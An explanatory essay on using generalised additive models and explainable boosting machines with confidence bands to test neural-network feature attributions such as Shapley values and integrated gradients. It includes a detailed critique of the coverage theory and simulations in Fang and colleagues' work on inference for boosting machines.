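# Additive models with confidence bands as a test of neural-network feature attributions

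## True effects, additive models and feature attributions

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. Given the model and one input (a loan application, for example), a method returns a score for each feature of that input, such as income or existing debt. These methods are usually applied to neural networks, because a network passes its input through layers of learned weights that a person cannot interpret by reading them one by one.

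The correct attribution scores are almost never known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on the same predictions across four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This disagreement does not show which method is wrong, or whether any is, since two methods may measure different things.

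A common check is to scramble the features with the highest scores and record how far the prediction falls. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, noted that the prediction can fall simply because a scrambled image may resemble nothing in the training data. No empirical test they could think of could separate artefacts of altering the data from faults in the model or in the attribution method. Many more tests have appeared since. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics, and they argue that many of these are unreliable largely because they lack an external reference.

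An external reference would have to come from a model whose feature effects anyone can read directly. Generalised additive models are the obvious candidate. Statistical theory can also put a confidence band around each effect they estimate, so they could provide a reference with its own margin of error, even for real data.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up one contribution per feature. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, started from linear regression and replaced each straight-line term with a smooth function whose shape comes from the data:

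g(E[Y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here E[Y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is an intercept, and f_j is the *component function* of feature j, a curve that gives the feature's contribution at each of its values. The *link function* g sets the scale on which the contributions add up.

A hypothetical school uses weekly study hours and days absent to predict a pupil's final mathematics grade, which ranges from 0 to 20. The average grade is 11, and each feature has three equally common values to keep the arithmetic simple.

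| Study hours | Effect on grade | Days absent | Effect on grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 5 | +0.5 |
| 7 | +1.5 | 20 | −1.5 |

A pupil who studies seven hours and misses twenty days gets a prediction of 11 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 11, which is the school average even though neither the pupil's study time nor number of absences is average.

Each column of effects sums to zero. Without this centring rule, the heights of the curves would be arbitrary, because adding 2 to every study effect and subtracting 2 from every absence effect would leave every prediction unchanged. Hastie and Tibshirani require each function to have an expected value of zero. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to the training sample, which makes the intercept equal to the sample mean.

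In the school example the link function changes nothing. If the school predicted passing or failing instead, the usual GAM would add up effects on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. An effect of +1 would then raise one pupil's chance of passing from 50% to 73%, but another's only from 90% to 96%. Attributions and component functions therefore have to be on the same scale before they can be compared.

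Fang and colleagues use a modern kind of GAM called the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It builds each component function from boosted trees, which are small decision trees added one at a time to correct the remaining errors. Each tree uses a single feature. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the guide to a widely used software version, each finished component function works as a lookup table, like the one above but with more rows.

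A sum of single-feature curves cannot express an *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Suppose long study hours do less for a pupil who is rarely in class, and the school takes off one further point when a pupil both studies seven hours and misses twenty days. Neither a curve for hours nor a curve for absences can represent that point. Some EBMs add functions of selected pairs of features, which give each of those pairs its own entry. An attribution method that returns one score per feature has no entry for the pair, so it has to divide the point between the two features.

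### How attribution methods score a feature

The *gradient* is the slope of the network's output with respect to one feature at the input in question. A slope is a different quantity from a contribution, although Sundararajan and colleagues call the gradient the natural analogue of a regression coefficient. If straight lines join the entries in the school's table, an extra hour between four and seven adds a third of a point, while seven hours of study contribute 1.5 points relative to the average. Worse, the gradient is zero wherever a function has levelled off. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at 2 is zero.

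*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as the remedy, add up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, a reference input such as an all-black image, to the actual input x:

IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_j dα

The scores sum to the difference between the predictions for the pupil and the baseline, so they depend on the choice of baseline. Against a baseline of four hours of study and five absences, a pupil with seven hours and twenty absences gets +1 for study and −2 for absence. Against a baseline of one hour and no absences, the same pupil gets +3.5 and −2.5, which are equally correct.

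*Shapley values* come from the theory of cooperative games. One reveals the features to the model one at a time, notes how far each arrival moves the expected prediction, and averages over all possible orders:

φ_j = (1/M!) × Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {j}) − v(S_R)]

M is the number of features, R runs over the M! orderings of the features, S_R is the set of features that come before j in R, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the machine-learning version SHAP. The SHAP scores for an input sum to the difference between the model's prediction for that input and its average prediction.

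*Partial dependence*, which Friedman (2001) proposed in *Greedy function approximation*, sets one feature to a chosen value in every row of the data, leaves the other features unchanged and averages the predictions. Repeating this over many values gives a curve for the whole dataset. A pupil's score for the feature can be the curve's height at that pupil's value minus the average prediction. When features are correlated, the average includes combinations of values that hardly ever occur, a problem that *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines at length.

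On an additive function, all of these methods except the plain gradient are meant to recover the same curves, up to the choice of baseline, and we can work out algebraically when they do. When features interact, the methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole change to the first feature, because it is the smaller one along the straight line between those points. Shapley values assign half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, which is a good reason to begin testing on functions without interactions, where it is clear whether a score is wrong.

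### Data truth and model truth

Now suppose the school trains a neural network on its records. Twenty absences actually lower a pupil's score by 1.5 points, but the network has learned a drop of only 0.3 because it had too little data. An attribution of −0.3 therefore describes the network correctly, while an attribution of −1.5 misdescribes it, even though that number happens to match the true effect at the school.

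An attribution can be judged against the effects in the process that generated the data (*data truth*) or against the effects in the fitted model (*model truth*). If a network learned the wrong effect, a faithful attribution matches model truth but not data truth.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distinction in this form. It examined which assumption to make in the Shapley formula about features not yet revealed. The *interventional* version draws their values independently of the known features, while the *observational* version draws them from their distribution given the known features. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero. Its observational score was not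 zero because it is correlated with features the model uses, and that score is an error if attributions are meant to be true to the model.

Chen and colleagues then argued that the better version depends on what the attributions are for. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's own model. To test this case, they trained a model of default on a large set of peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features by attribution and reset the top ones to their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they ranked features by interventional rather than observational scores. A biologist, by contrast, may want to find the genes behind a drug response. For this case, they took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000 plus noise, and fitted a sparse linear model. The observational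 ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

The gene result is limited evidence that attributions recover the true effects, because the ranking of genes can improve even if the individual scores do not match any effect in the simulation. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and it may pick the wrong one. Spreading credit over the group makes the right gene more likely to rank high, but it also gives credit to genes that have no effect. Comparing attributions with component functions is a stricter test because it concerns the size and shape of each effect.

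Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, draw on the philosophy of science to make much the same distinction, between auditing a model and learning about the phenomenon behind the data. They trace several disputes over interpretation methods to a failure to say which of the two is the goal. An auditor may care how a model behaves on unrealistic combinations of features, because that behaviour is a fact about the model, but it is of no use to a scientist studying the phenomenon. They also argue that, without further assumptions, an ordinary predictive model can at best reveal associations between features and outcome. The same limit applies to a GAM fitted to observational data. Its curve for absences describes how grades differ between pupils who study equally long but miss different numbers of days, and this may or may not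 match how a truant's grades would change if they came back to class.

### Three designs for a test

One way to get correct attributions to test against, design A, is to explain a model that is itself additive. The tester runs the attribution method on the model as a black box, then reads the true contributions off the model's component functions. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) did this in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* with random formulas, fitted GAMs and networks built as sums of smaller networks. Where a term contained an interaction, they compared it with the sum of the scores for the features involved. This design tests the scores against model truth, meaning the model's own terms, so the test is valid even if the model fits its data badly.

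The drawback of design A is that the networks people want explained are rarely additive. Carmichael and Scheirer reply that we should not expect a method that does poorly on additive models to do well on black boxes. That is reasonable, but a method that does well on additive models may still do poorly on black boxes. EBMs are also unsuitable for testing methods that rely on gradients, because an EBM's output changes in steps and its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Those methods need a smooth additive model or an additive network instead.

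Design B puts the known effects in the data. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, open with a process in which

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

and train an ordinary network on 2,000 simulated cases. When X₃ equals 1.5, its true term is 2.25, and the tester can see whether the attribution agrees once the two share a baseline. This is a test on a real trained network, with no additive structure forced on it. But the known effects are data truth, and the attribution reaches them only by way of whatever the network learned. A mismatch may be the network's error or the method's. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object to benchmarks that fix the right answer without reference to the model, for just this reason. They keep the synthetic data but take model truth as their standard: they remove a component of the input and record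 how far the trained model's output changes.

In Design C, the tester fits a GAM with confidence bands to real data, trains a network on the same features and outcome, and checks whether the network's attributions, suitably centred, follow the GAM's curves or fall outside the bands.

Designs A and B don't need a confidence band to supply the true effects, because the tester wrote them down or can read them off. Only in design C does a statistician have to estimate the effects and use the band in place of the truth. That band refers to the data-generating process, so a network's attributions can lie well outside it and still describe the network perfectly.

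The band's guarantee also depends on assumptions. Fang and colleagues, who draw intervals around an EBM's curves for a public obesity dataset, assume that the true expected outcome is a sum of single-feature functions, that none of these functions is steeper than some fixed limit, and that the errors are independent with constant variance. A researcher can make all of these assumptions true in simulated data, but nobody can be sure that additivity holds in the obesity data. If a strong interaction is present, the guarantee no longer holds, and a flexible network may have correctly learned that interaction.

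Freiesleben and colleagues give a small example from school records in Portugal. A straight line that predicts the mathematics grade from the Portuguese grade has a slope of 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network with access to all the recorded features cut the mean squared error on held-out pupils from 16.0 to 8.9. Suppose someone computed the network's attributions for the Portuguese grade and found an effect of 0.4 per point. The interval would exclude that value, but the line would be a poor test of the attributions because it is less accurate than the network and its slope, with a single predictor, also reflects everything that goes along with a good Portuguese grade. A GAM on the same features as the network would remove the single-predictor problem, but it might still be less accurate than the network.

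## What a confidence band for one feature's effect guarantees

A 95% confidence band around a component function should contain the true curve in 95% of repeated samples, but this guarantee can mean several things for a whole curve. Here f(x) is the true effect of a feature at the value x, and I(x) is the interval computed at x from one sample.

- *Pointwise coverage* at x is the share of samples in which I(x) contains f(x).
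- *Across-the-function coverage* is the average of the pointwise coverages over the feature's values in the data.
- *Simultaneous coverage* is the share of samples in which I(x) contains f(x) at every x at once.

Suppose that three of a school's 100 pupils study for exactly four hours a week, in a club whose teaching raises their grades by 3 points. Nobody else studies for exactly four hours, so the true curve for study hours has a narrow peak there. A smooth estimate blends these three pupils with others who study slightly more or less, so it puts the effect at about 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.3. These numbers vary from sample to sample, but the interval never reaches 3. For each of the other 97 pupils, the interval contains the true effect in 98% of samples.

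The across-the-function coverage is (97 × 98% + 3 × 0%) / 100, or 95.1%, even though the pointwise coverage at four hours and the simultaneous coverage are both zero. If a neural network learned the peak and an attribution method correctly gave a club member +3, that score would fall outside the band in every sample.

Pointwise coverage of 95% at every x would solve the club members' problem, but it would not support a claim about the whole curve. If the errors at 100 values of x were independent, all 100 intervals would contain the truth in only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of samples. Errors at neighbouring values tend to be correlated, so the real figure is higher, but still below 95%. The Bonferroni correction, a crude remedy, uses a 99.95% interval at each of the 100 values. These intervals extend 3.48 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, and all 100 contain the truth in at least 95%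 of samples.

### Spline intervals and smoothing bias

The classical intervals for component functions come from smoothing splines. For a single feature, the spline estimate is the curve that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + ρ ∫ f″(x)² dx

The first term penalises distance from the data and the second penalises curvature. The smoothing parameter ρ sets the balance between them. With a very large ρ the estimate is a straight line, and with a very small ρ it fits the noise.

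Smoothing makes the estimate more stable, but it also flattens peaks and fills in troughs. This *smoothing bias* does not average out over repeated samples. In the club example, it accounts for the 2.2-point gap between 0.8 and 3. An interval based only on sample-to-sample variation is therefore in the wrong place, even if its width reflects that variation accurately.

Wahba (1983), in *Bayesian "confidence intervals" for the cross-validated smoothing spline*, allows for the bias by treating the penalty as a prior belief that smooth curves are more probable than wiggly ones. The fitted values are Ay, where y is the vector of outcomes and A is a matrix that shrinks each pattern in the data by a factor between 0 and 1. Their sampling covariance is σ²A², where σ² is the noise variance. The Bayesian posterior covariance is larger, σ²A. For a pattern that A shrinks to 80% of its size, the sampling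 variance is 0.64σ² and the posterior variance is 0.80σ². The difference, 0.16σ², equals the expected squared bias if the true curve is drawn from the prior.

Nychka (1988), in *Bayesian confidence intervals for smoothing splines*, explained why the intervals work even though the true curve is fixed and was not drawn from a prior. At a data point picked at random, the estimate's error is the bias at that point plus a random part. If the bias is small compared with the random part, the total error is close to normal, with about the variance that the Bayesian formula gives. The intervals then contain the truth at about 95% of the points, on average. This argument applies only to across-the-function coverage. Coverage at a peak can be much lower, as long as it is a little higher elsewhere.

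Marra and Wood's *Coverage properties of confidence intervals for generalized additive model components* (2011) extended Nychka's argument to the curves of a GAM. In their simulations, the across-the-function coverage was close to the nominal rate and depended surprisingly little on the exact smoothing parameter. This requires avoiding heavy oversmoothing, which would make the bias too large relative to the sampling variability.

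Marra and Wood also found an exception: coverage was poor for effects that are close to a straight line. Centring helps to explain why. A centred straight line has the form b(x − x̄), where x̄ is the feature's mean, so its estimate at x̄ is zero whatever the slope. The standard error there is zero too. Now suppose the true effect bends slightly:

f(x) = b(x − x̄) + 0.02 × [(x − x̄)² − 4]

where 4 is the variance of the feature, so that the curve still averages zero. At x̄ the true effect is −0.08. If the smoother has settled on a straight line, its interval at x̄ has no width at all and misses this value every time. Close to x̄ the interval is still too narrow.

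As a remedy, Marra and Wood propose computing the interval for each curve as if only the other terms in the model had to be centred. In effect, this adds the uncertainty about the overall average to the uncertainty about the curve. With 400 pupils and a noise standard deviation of 3 points, the interval at x̄ would then extend 1.96 × 3/√400 = 0.29 to either side, more than enough to cover an error of 0.08. This improved coverage in their study. The correction matters for testing attributions because a straight-line effect is the obvious first case to try.

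### From boosted trees to a weighted average

EBMs had no comparable theory. According to Fang and colleagues, the error bars around an EBM's curves usually come from bootstrapping, which refits the model to many resampled versions of the data. This is slow and has only a heuristic justification. They changed the boosting procedure so that its limit is simple enough to analyse.

A regression tree predicts a case's outcome by averaging the outcomes of the training cases in the same leaf. If a leaf contains 50 training pupils, each has a weight of 1/50 in the prediction and all other pupils have a weight of zero. As long as the leaves stay fixed, the prediction is a linear function of the training outcomes.

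Ordinary boosting adds up such trees, each fitted to the residuals that the earlier trees left over. Fang and colleagues take a running average instead, a technique from Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Boulevard*:

Ordinary boosting: f_b = f_{b−1} + λ t_b

Averaged boosting: f_b = ((b − 1)/b) f_{b−1} + (λ/b) t_b

Here t_b is the tree from round b and λ is the learning rate. A sum of the trees can keep growing until it fits the noise, but their average stabilizes because each new tree starts with less weight than the previous one started with.

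It settles too low, however. Suppose the true effect is +1.5, there is no noise and λ is 1. Once the average reaches 0.75, the residual is also 0.75, so each new tree predicts 0.75 and the average stays where it is. In general the limit f* solves f* = λ(f − f*), which gives

f* = λ/(1 + λ) × f

To undo the shrinkage, the algorithm multiplies its final curves by (1 + λ)/λ, which is 2 in this example.

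With several features and noisy data, the fitted curve for feature k, before this rescaling, converges at the training cases to

J K⁽ᵏ⁾ [λ⁻¹ I + J K]⁻¹ y

Entry (i, j) of the matrix K⁽ᵏ⁾ is the average weight of case j in a tree's prediction for case i, so it is large when the two cases often share a leaf. K is the sum of these matrices over all features, I is the identity matrix, and J subtracts the mean. This form is a kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similar cases and shrinks the result. Its advantage is that the estimate at any value x is a weighted sum of the outcomes, Σ rᵢ(x) yᵢ, with fixed, computable weights.

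A weighted sum of many independent errors is approximately normal, provided that no single weight dominates, and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The central limit theorem that Fang and colleagues state for each curve has this form:

(f̂(x) − c f(x)) / ‖r(x)‖ → N(0, σ²)

Here f̂(x) is the curve before rescaling and ‖r(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The factor c depends on the algorithm. Algorithm 1 fits a tree for every feature in parallel, all to the same residuals, and has c = λ/(1 + λ). Algorithm 2 leaves a feature's own curve out when it computes the residuals for that feature's next tree. Its curves don't shrink, so c = 1. (An informal version of the theorem, earlier in the paper, multiplies the estimate by c instead, which would shrink it a second time.)

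Dividing by c gives the interval:

f̂(x)/c ± z σ̂ ‖r(x)‖/c

where σ̂ is the estimated noise level and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Say that λ is 1, the raw estimate for seven hours of study is 0.75, σ̂ is 3 points and ‖r(x)‖ is 0.04. The interval is then 1.5 ± 0.47. An ordinary average over 156 pupils would have the same margin of error, which gives an idea of how much data the estimate at that one value draws on.

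The theorem applies to one value of x at a time, so the shaded areas that Fang and colleagues draw around whole curves are pointwise intervals placed side by side. A tester who wants simultaneous coverage at a limited number of values can use the Bonferroni correction. The paper also includes "reproduction intervals", which are √2 times as wide and are meant to contain the estimate the same procedure would give on a fresh dataset, rather than the true curve. Neither interval accounts for the errors of another kind of model, such as a neural network.

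EBM software sorts each feature into bins, usually at most a few hundred, which lets Fang and colleagues compute the intervals in a time that does not depend on the number of cases. However, the intervals then describe a model that assigns the same effect to every value in a bin. One option they suggest is about n^(1/3) bins for n cases. With 1,000 pupils that makes ten bins, and the study club's peak would be lost within one of them. Their default alternatives of 64 or 255 bins are finer but leave fewer pupils in each bin.

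### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a numerical outcome that is the sum of the features' effects plus noise (additivity). Fang and colleagues leave discrete outcomes to future work, so their theorem does not cover an EBM that predicts pass or fail on the log-odds scale. The effects must be limited in steepness (the Lipschitz condition), and the errors must be independent with constant variance. The data must also be reasonably dense throughout the range of the features, without long stretches that contain hardly any cases.

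The leaves of the trees must not depend on the outcomes that the trees average. Otherwise a tree may split off a few pupils because they were lucky in the exam, and its average for them will be too high. The weights would then depend on the noise, and the variance formula would fail. Choosing the leaves on one part of the data and computing the averages on another satisfies this condition. From some round onwards, the leaves must also be drawn independently from a fixed distribution. According to Fang and colleagues, the algorithms tend to perform well even without these conditions.

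Overlap between features is a harder problem. Algorithm 1 requires features to be nearly orthogonal, which means that no function of study hours may correlate appreciably with any function of absences. Independent features satisfy this, but pupils who skip school probably also study less. Suppose two features are almost copies of each other, with a joint effect of +1.5, and λ is 1. Both curves settle at 0.5, because 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 leaves a residual of 0.5. Doubling them gives 1.0 each, for a total of 2.0, which is a third too high. A learning rate of 1/p, where p is the number of features, guarantees that Algorithm 1 converges without the orthogonality assumption, but it does not correct the scale, and the total in this example would be 2.25.

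Algorithm 2 has a weaker condition, which Fang and colleagues call feature-kernel distinctness. The number c₃ limits how much of any pattern across the cases can survive being smoothed over one feature and then over another. Both c₃ and (p − 1)c₃ must be below 1. They estimated (p − 1)c₃ on five real datasets. It was 0.007 for census data on adult incomes, 0.001 for bike sharing, 0.002 for the energy efficiency of buildings and 0.0003 for California house prices. For a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features, including the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, it was 1.61, so the condition failed.

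The small values are somewhat suspect. If the smoothers are accurate, each one leaves a straight-line function of its own feature almost unchanged. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 must then have a c₃ of at least about 0.9, because smoothing a straight line in one feature over the other retains that much of it. With 11 features, the condition would rule out any pair with a correlation above 0.1. Latitude and longitude are strongly correlated in the California data, so a value of 0.0003 suggests that the estimated smoothers flattened nearly everything, or that the estimate is on some other scale. Fang and colleagues respond to the concern about correlation with an example in which x₁ and x₂² are uncorrelated although x₁ and x₂ are correlated. But the condition applies to every pair of functions, so an example with one pair doesn't show that it holds.

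Smoothing bias also returns, because a steep curve can change appreciably within a leaf. The theorem allows leaf width to shrink in proportion to n^(−1/3), the same rate as the standard error. But an interval centred on the estimate has the right coverage only if the bias shrinks faster than the standard error. In the appendix, Fang and colleagues bound the leakage from other features into a curve by a term of order n^(−1/3) log n, and drop it because it tends to zero. That bound does not tend to zero when divided by the standard error, so the published proof does not rule out a bias comparable to the width of the interval. The standard remedy is to use narrower leaves, which makes the intervals wider.

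### Coverage in simulations

These doubts make simulations important evidence. Fang and colleagues generated 1,000 cases from additive functions of 5, 10, 15 or 20 correlated features. They built the functions by cycling through five curves: a sine wave, a parabola, a square root, a straight line and a step, which breaks the steepness assumption. They repeated each setting ten times and compared Algorithm 2 with an ordinary EBM whose intervals came from 250 bootstrap samples. The target coverage was 95%.

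| Features | Bootstrap EBM: coverage | Width | Error | Algorithm 2: coverage | Width | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.290 | 0.386 | 0.514 | 0.951 | 2.609 | 0.661 |
| 10 | 0.373 | 0.545 | 0.537 | 0.951 | 3.069 | 0.788 |
| 15 | 0.453 | 0.675 | 0.563 | 0.945 | 3.520 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.511 | 0.801 | 0.583 | 0.948 | 3.901 | 1.004 |

The error is the root mean squared error. All of these figures describe the model's whole prediction, not individual curves. Algorithm 2 reached the target with intervals five to seven times as wide as the bootstrap's, and its predictions were 29% less accurate with 5 features and 72% less accurate with 20. It was also three to nine times as fast. A third method, an earlier boosting algorithm that does not assume additivity, had coverage between 0.935 and 0.956. Its error was lower than Algorithm 2's with 5 features and higher with 10 or more.

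Fang and colleagues conclude that the bootstrap severely undercovers, but much of the shortfall may have a less dramatic explanation. If prediction errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.514, an interval 0.386 wide will contain the target 29% of the time, matching the table's figure for 5 features. The same calculation reproduces all eight coverage figures to within 0.015. Coverage and error therefore seem to have been measured against the same target, which could be either the true function or the noisy outcomes.

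The way the errors grow suggests that the intervals were checked against the noisy outcomes rather than the true function. For both methods, the squared error rises almost linearly with the number of features and extrapolates to about 0.24 at zero features. A model with no features would estimate only an average, so nearly all of that 0.24 is probably noise in the outcomes. A confidence interval for the true function is not meant to contain that noise. With the noise removed, the bootstrap intervals would contain the true function in roughly 80% of cases, which is still too low but well above 29%. Algorithm 2's intervals would contain it almost always, which would make them far too wide as confidence intervals.

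Tests of attributions depend on the coverage of individual curves, for which there is less evidence. Fang and colleagues plot intervals and coverage for each of the four features in one synthetic function, made up of sine, cosine, quadratic and linear terms. They describe coverage and width as good and call their argument qualitative. None of the four curves has a narrow peak. For the same function, with 2,000 cases and 50 repetitions, coverage of the whole prediction was close to the target, while coverage of the reproduction intervals was somewhat above it.

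### Coverage and accuracy on real data

Fang and colleagues also report coverage on four real datasets with between 95 and 127 features, covering bankruptcies in Taiwan, complications after heart attacks, crime rates in American communities, and results of the video game Dota 2. They give a range of 0.948 to 0.956, although one entry in their table is 0.943. Nobody knows the true effects in these datasets, or even the true expected outcomes, so these figures can't be the coverage of a component function. The paper doesn't define them, but they are presumably the share of observed outcomes that fell inside prediction intervals.

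That would be a weak check on the curves. If the noise again has a standard deviation of 3 points, a 95% prediction interval extends about 5.9 points to either side. If a model overestimates every pupil's grade by half a point, its intervals still contain 94.7% of the grades. A confidence interval of ±0.2 around the same estimate would miss the true value every time.

In their synthetic experiments, Fang and colleagues also applied a *conformal* correction to the prediction intervals, which adjusts their width until they contain the right share of outcomes in held-out data. Conformal methods guarantee coverage under minimal assumptions, even when the model is badly wrong, so if the figures for the real datasets include this correction, they give almost no information about whether the additive model is right. Fang and colleagues also note that conformal methods do not directly give intervals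 for the individual curves.

On three of the four datasets, Algorithm 2's prediction error was close to that of an ordinary EBM (for example, 0.140 against 0.135 on the crime data). For Dota 2, the table gives 0.142 against 0.013, which is either a misprint or a tenfold gap. The text calls the errors comparable and does not mention this difference.

Fang and colleagues separately compared Algorithm 1 with models that can represent interactions, using data on wine quality, obesity and air quality. After extensive tuning, Algorithm 1 was competitive with ordinary EBMs and more accurate than a linear model, but random forests and gradient boosting did better than either kind of EBM. They attribute the gap to interactions in the data. Without such tuning, the ranking was reversed on the diabetes data and a simple sine curve because the gradient boosting methods soon overfitted.

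The gap matters more for the bands than for the predictions because, if interactions explain it, the bands for these datasets describe at best an additive approximation to the expected outcome. In the obesity data, the curves from Algorithm 1 and from an ordinary EBM largely agree, except on how gender affects weight. Fang and colleagues argue that this effect should be higher for men than for women. Their argument is a sensible reason to prefer one curve, but it comes from outside the data, and the intervals did not establish which curve to prefer.

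### Neural and sparse additive models

Neural additive models, which add up the outputs of one small network per feature, are smooth enough to serve as a reference for gradient-based methods. Bouchiat and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, put intervals around each feature's curve by means of a Laplace approximation. Training first finds the most probable weights under a prior. The method then treats the uncertainty about the weights as a normal distribution around that point, which is narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly worsen the fit. A linear approximation to each small network turns this into a variance for its curve:

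Var f_k(x) ≈ g_k(x)ᵀ Σ_k g_k(x)

where g_k(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights and Σ_k is their approximate covariance.

The result is a *credible interval*, a range that contains the effect with 95% probability if one accepts the prior and the approximations. This does not imply any particular coverage over repeated samples. Wahba's intervals are also Bayesian, but Nychka's argument connects them to repeated sampling. Laplace intervals for neural additive models have no comparable theorem. The approximation also describes only one solution, while a network trained from a different starting point may learn a different curve. If it treats the weights of different small networks as independent, it will miss the uncertainty that arises when two features can substitute for each other. A tester can still use such intervals, but would have to measure their coverage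 in simulations that resemble the data.

Sparse additive models have a much stronger guarantee. They are designed for data with many features, possibly more than there are cases, where only a few features have any effect. The usual estimators apply a penalty that sets most of the curves to zero and biases the rest, so a naive interval around the remaining curves would be invalid. Lu, Kolar and Liu (2020), in *Kernel Meets Sieve*, estimate the curve of interest by local averaging and the other curves with splines, then correct for the penalty's bias. They set the width of the band by approximating the distribution of the estimate's largest error over the whole curve. They prove that the band is asymptotically honest, which means that in large samples its simultaneous coverage reaches the stated rate uniformly over a class of true functions.

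Of these methods, only the sparse band has a theorem that covers a whole curve simultaneously. The theorem for EBMs covers one value at a time, and the argument for splines covers an average over values. A tester who wants to claim that an attribution curve leaves the band *somewhere* needs a simultaneous band. The sparse band still depends on additivity, on sufficiently smooth curves and on most features having no effect. The last assumption is often doubtful when a dataset has only ten or twenty features, chosen because they seemed relevant.

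## When attributions should equal additive effects

Each attribution method uses a different rule to convert a GAM's component functions into scores. Let F(x) be the GAM's prediction on the scale where its terms add up.

For interventional Shapley values, revealing feature j replaces the average of f_j with its height at x_j and leaves all other terms as they were. The expected prediction moves by the same amount whichever features came earlier, so averaging over the orderings changes nothing:

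φ_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]

If the method averages over the data used to centre the curve, the second term is zero and the score equals the component function. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that this holds no matter how strongly the features depend on one another.

In an additive model F, the slope with respect to feature j is f_j′, whatever the values of the other features. Integrated gradients add up that slope from the baseline value x′_j to x_j, which gives f_j(x_j) − f_j(x′_j). This fails if the curve f_j has jumps. An EBM's curves are step functions, so its integrated gradients are zero even where f_j(x_j) and f_j(x′_j) differ. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a sufficient condition for the equality, which is that the function has limited steepness and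 its slope exists at almost every point of the path.

The plain gradient returns f_j′(x_j). Partial dependence sets feature j to x_j in every row, which makes the average prediction β₀ + f_j(x_j). Subtracting the overall average prediction leaves f_j(x_j).

One pupil's study time, 5.5 hours, is halfway between two entries in the school's table, +0.5 and +1.5. If straight lines join the entries, the methods should return the following scores for study time.

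| Method | Correct result | Score at 5.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley value | f_j(x_j) minus its mean | +1.0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 4 hours | f_j(x_j) − f_j(x′_j) | +0.5 |
| Gradient | f_j′(x_j) | +0.33 per hour |
| Centred partial dependence | f_j(x_j) minus its mean | +1.0 |

A tester who expected +1.0 from every method would fail two of them for giving the right answer.

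Shapley values and integrated gradients differ here only in their baseline. Integrated gradients averaged over many baselines drawn from the data give f_j(x_j) minus its mean. A Shapley value computed against a single reference pupil gives f_j(x_j) − f_j(x′_j). Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that the Shapley values for several baselines are the average of the values computed for each baseline.

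This matters because software often averages over a small sample of rows to save time, such as the 100 that Bilodeau and colleagues used. The school's study effects have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so their mean over 100 random pupils will typically be off by about 0.15. Every pupil's score for study then has the same error. A tester can remove it by subtracting the average study score over the whole training sample from each pupil's score.

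The use of a confidence band also depends on the attribution method. A band around f_j applies directly to Shapley values and partial dependence. Testing integrated gradients requires an interval for the difference between the curve's heights at x and x′. In the EBMs of Fang and colleagues, that difference is a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x′), so their formula should still apply. The gradient is harder to test because a curve can rise and fall steeply within a narrow band.

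### Log-odds and probabilities

For a GAM that predicts passing or failing, the identities hold only on the log-odds scale. Suppose the log-odds of passing are 2 plus an effect of study plus an effect of attendance. Each effect is equally likely to be +2 or −2, and the two features are independent. On the log-odds scale, a pupil who studies a lot has a Shapley value of +2 for study regardless of attendance.

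On the probability scale, the same pupil's Shapley value for study is 0.14 with good attendance and 0.30 with poor attendance. Good attendance already makes a pass likely, so study can raise the probability by less. Converting log-odds to probability creates an interaction between study and attendance that the model does not have on the log-odds scale. Converting 0.14 or 0.30 back to +2 requires knowing the pupil's attendance.

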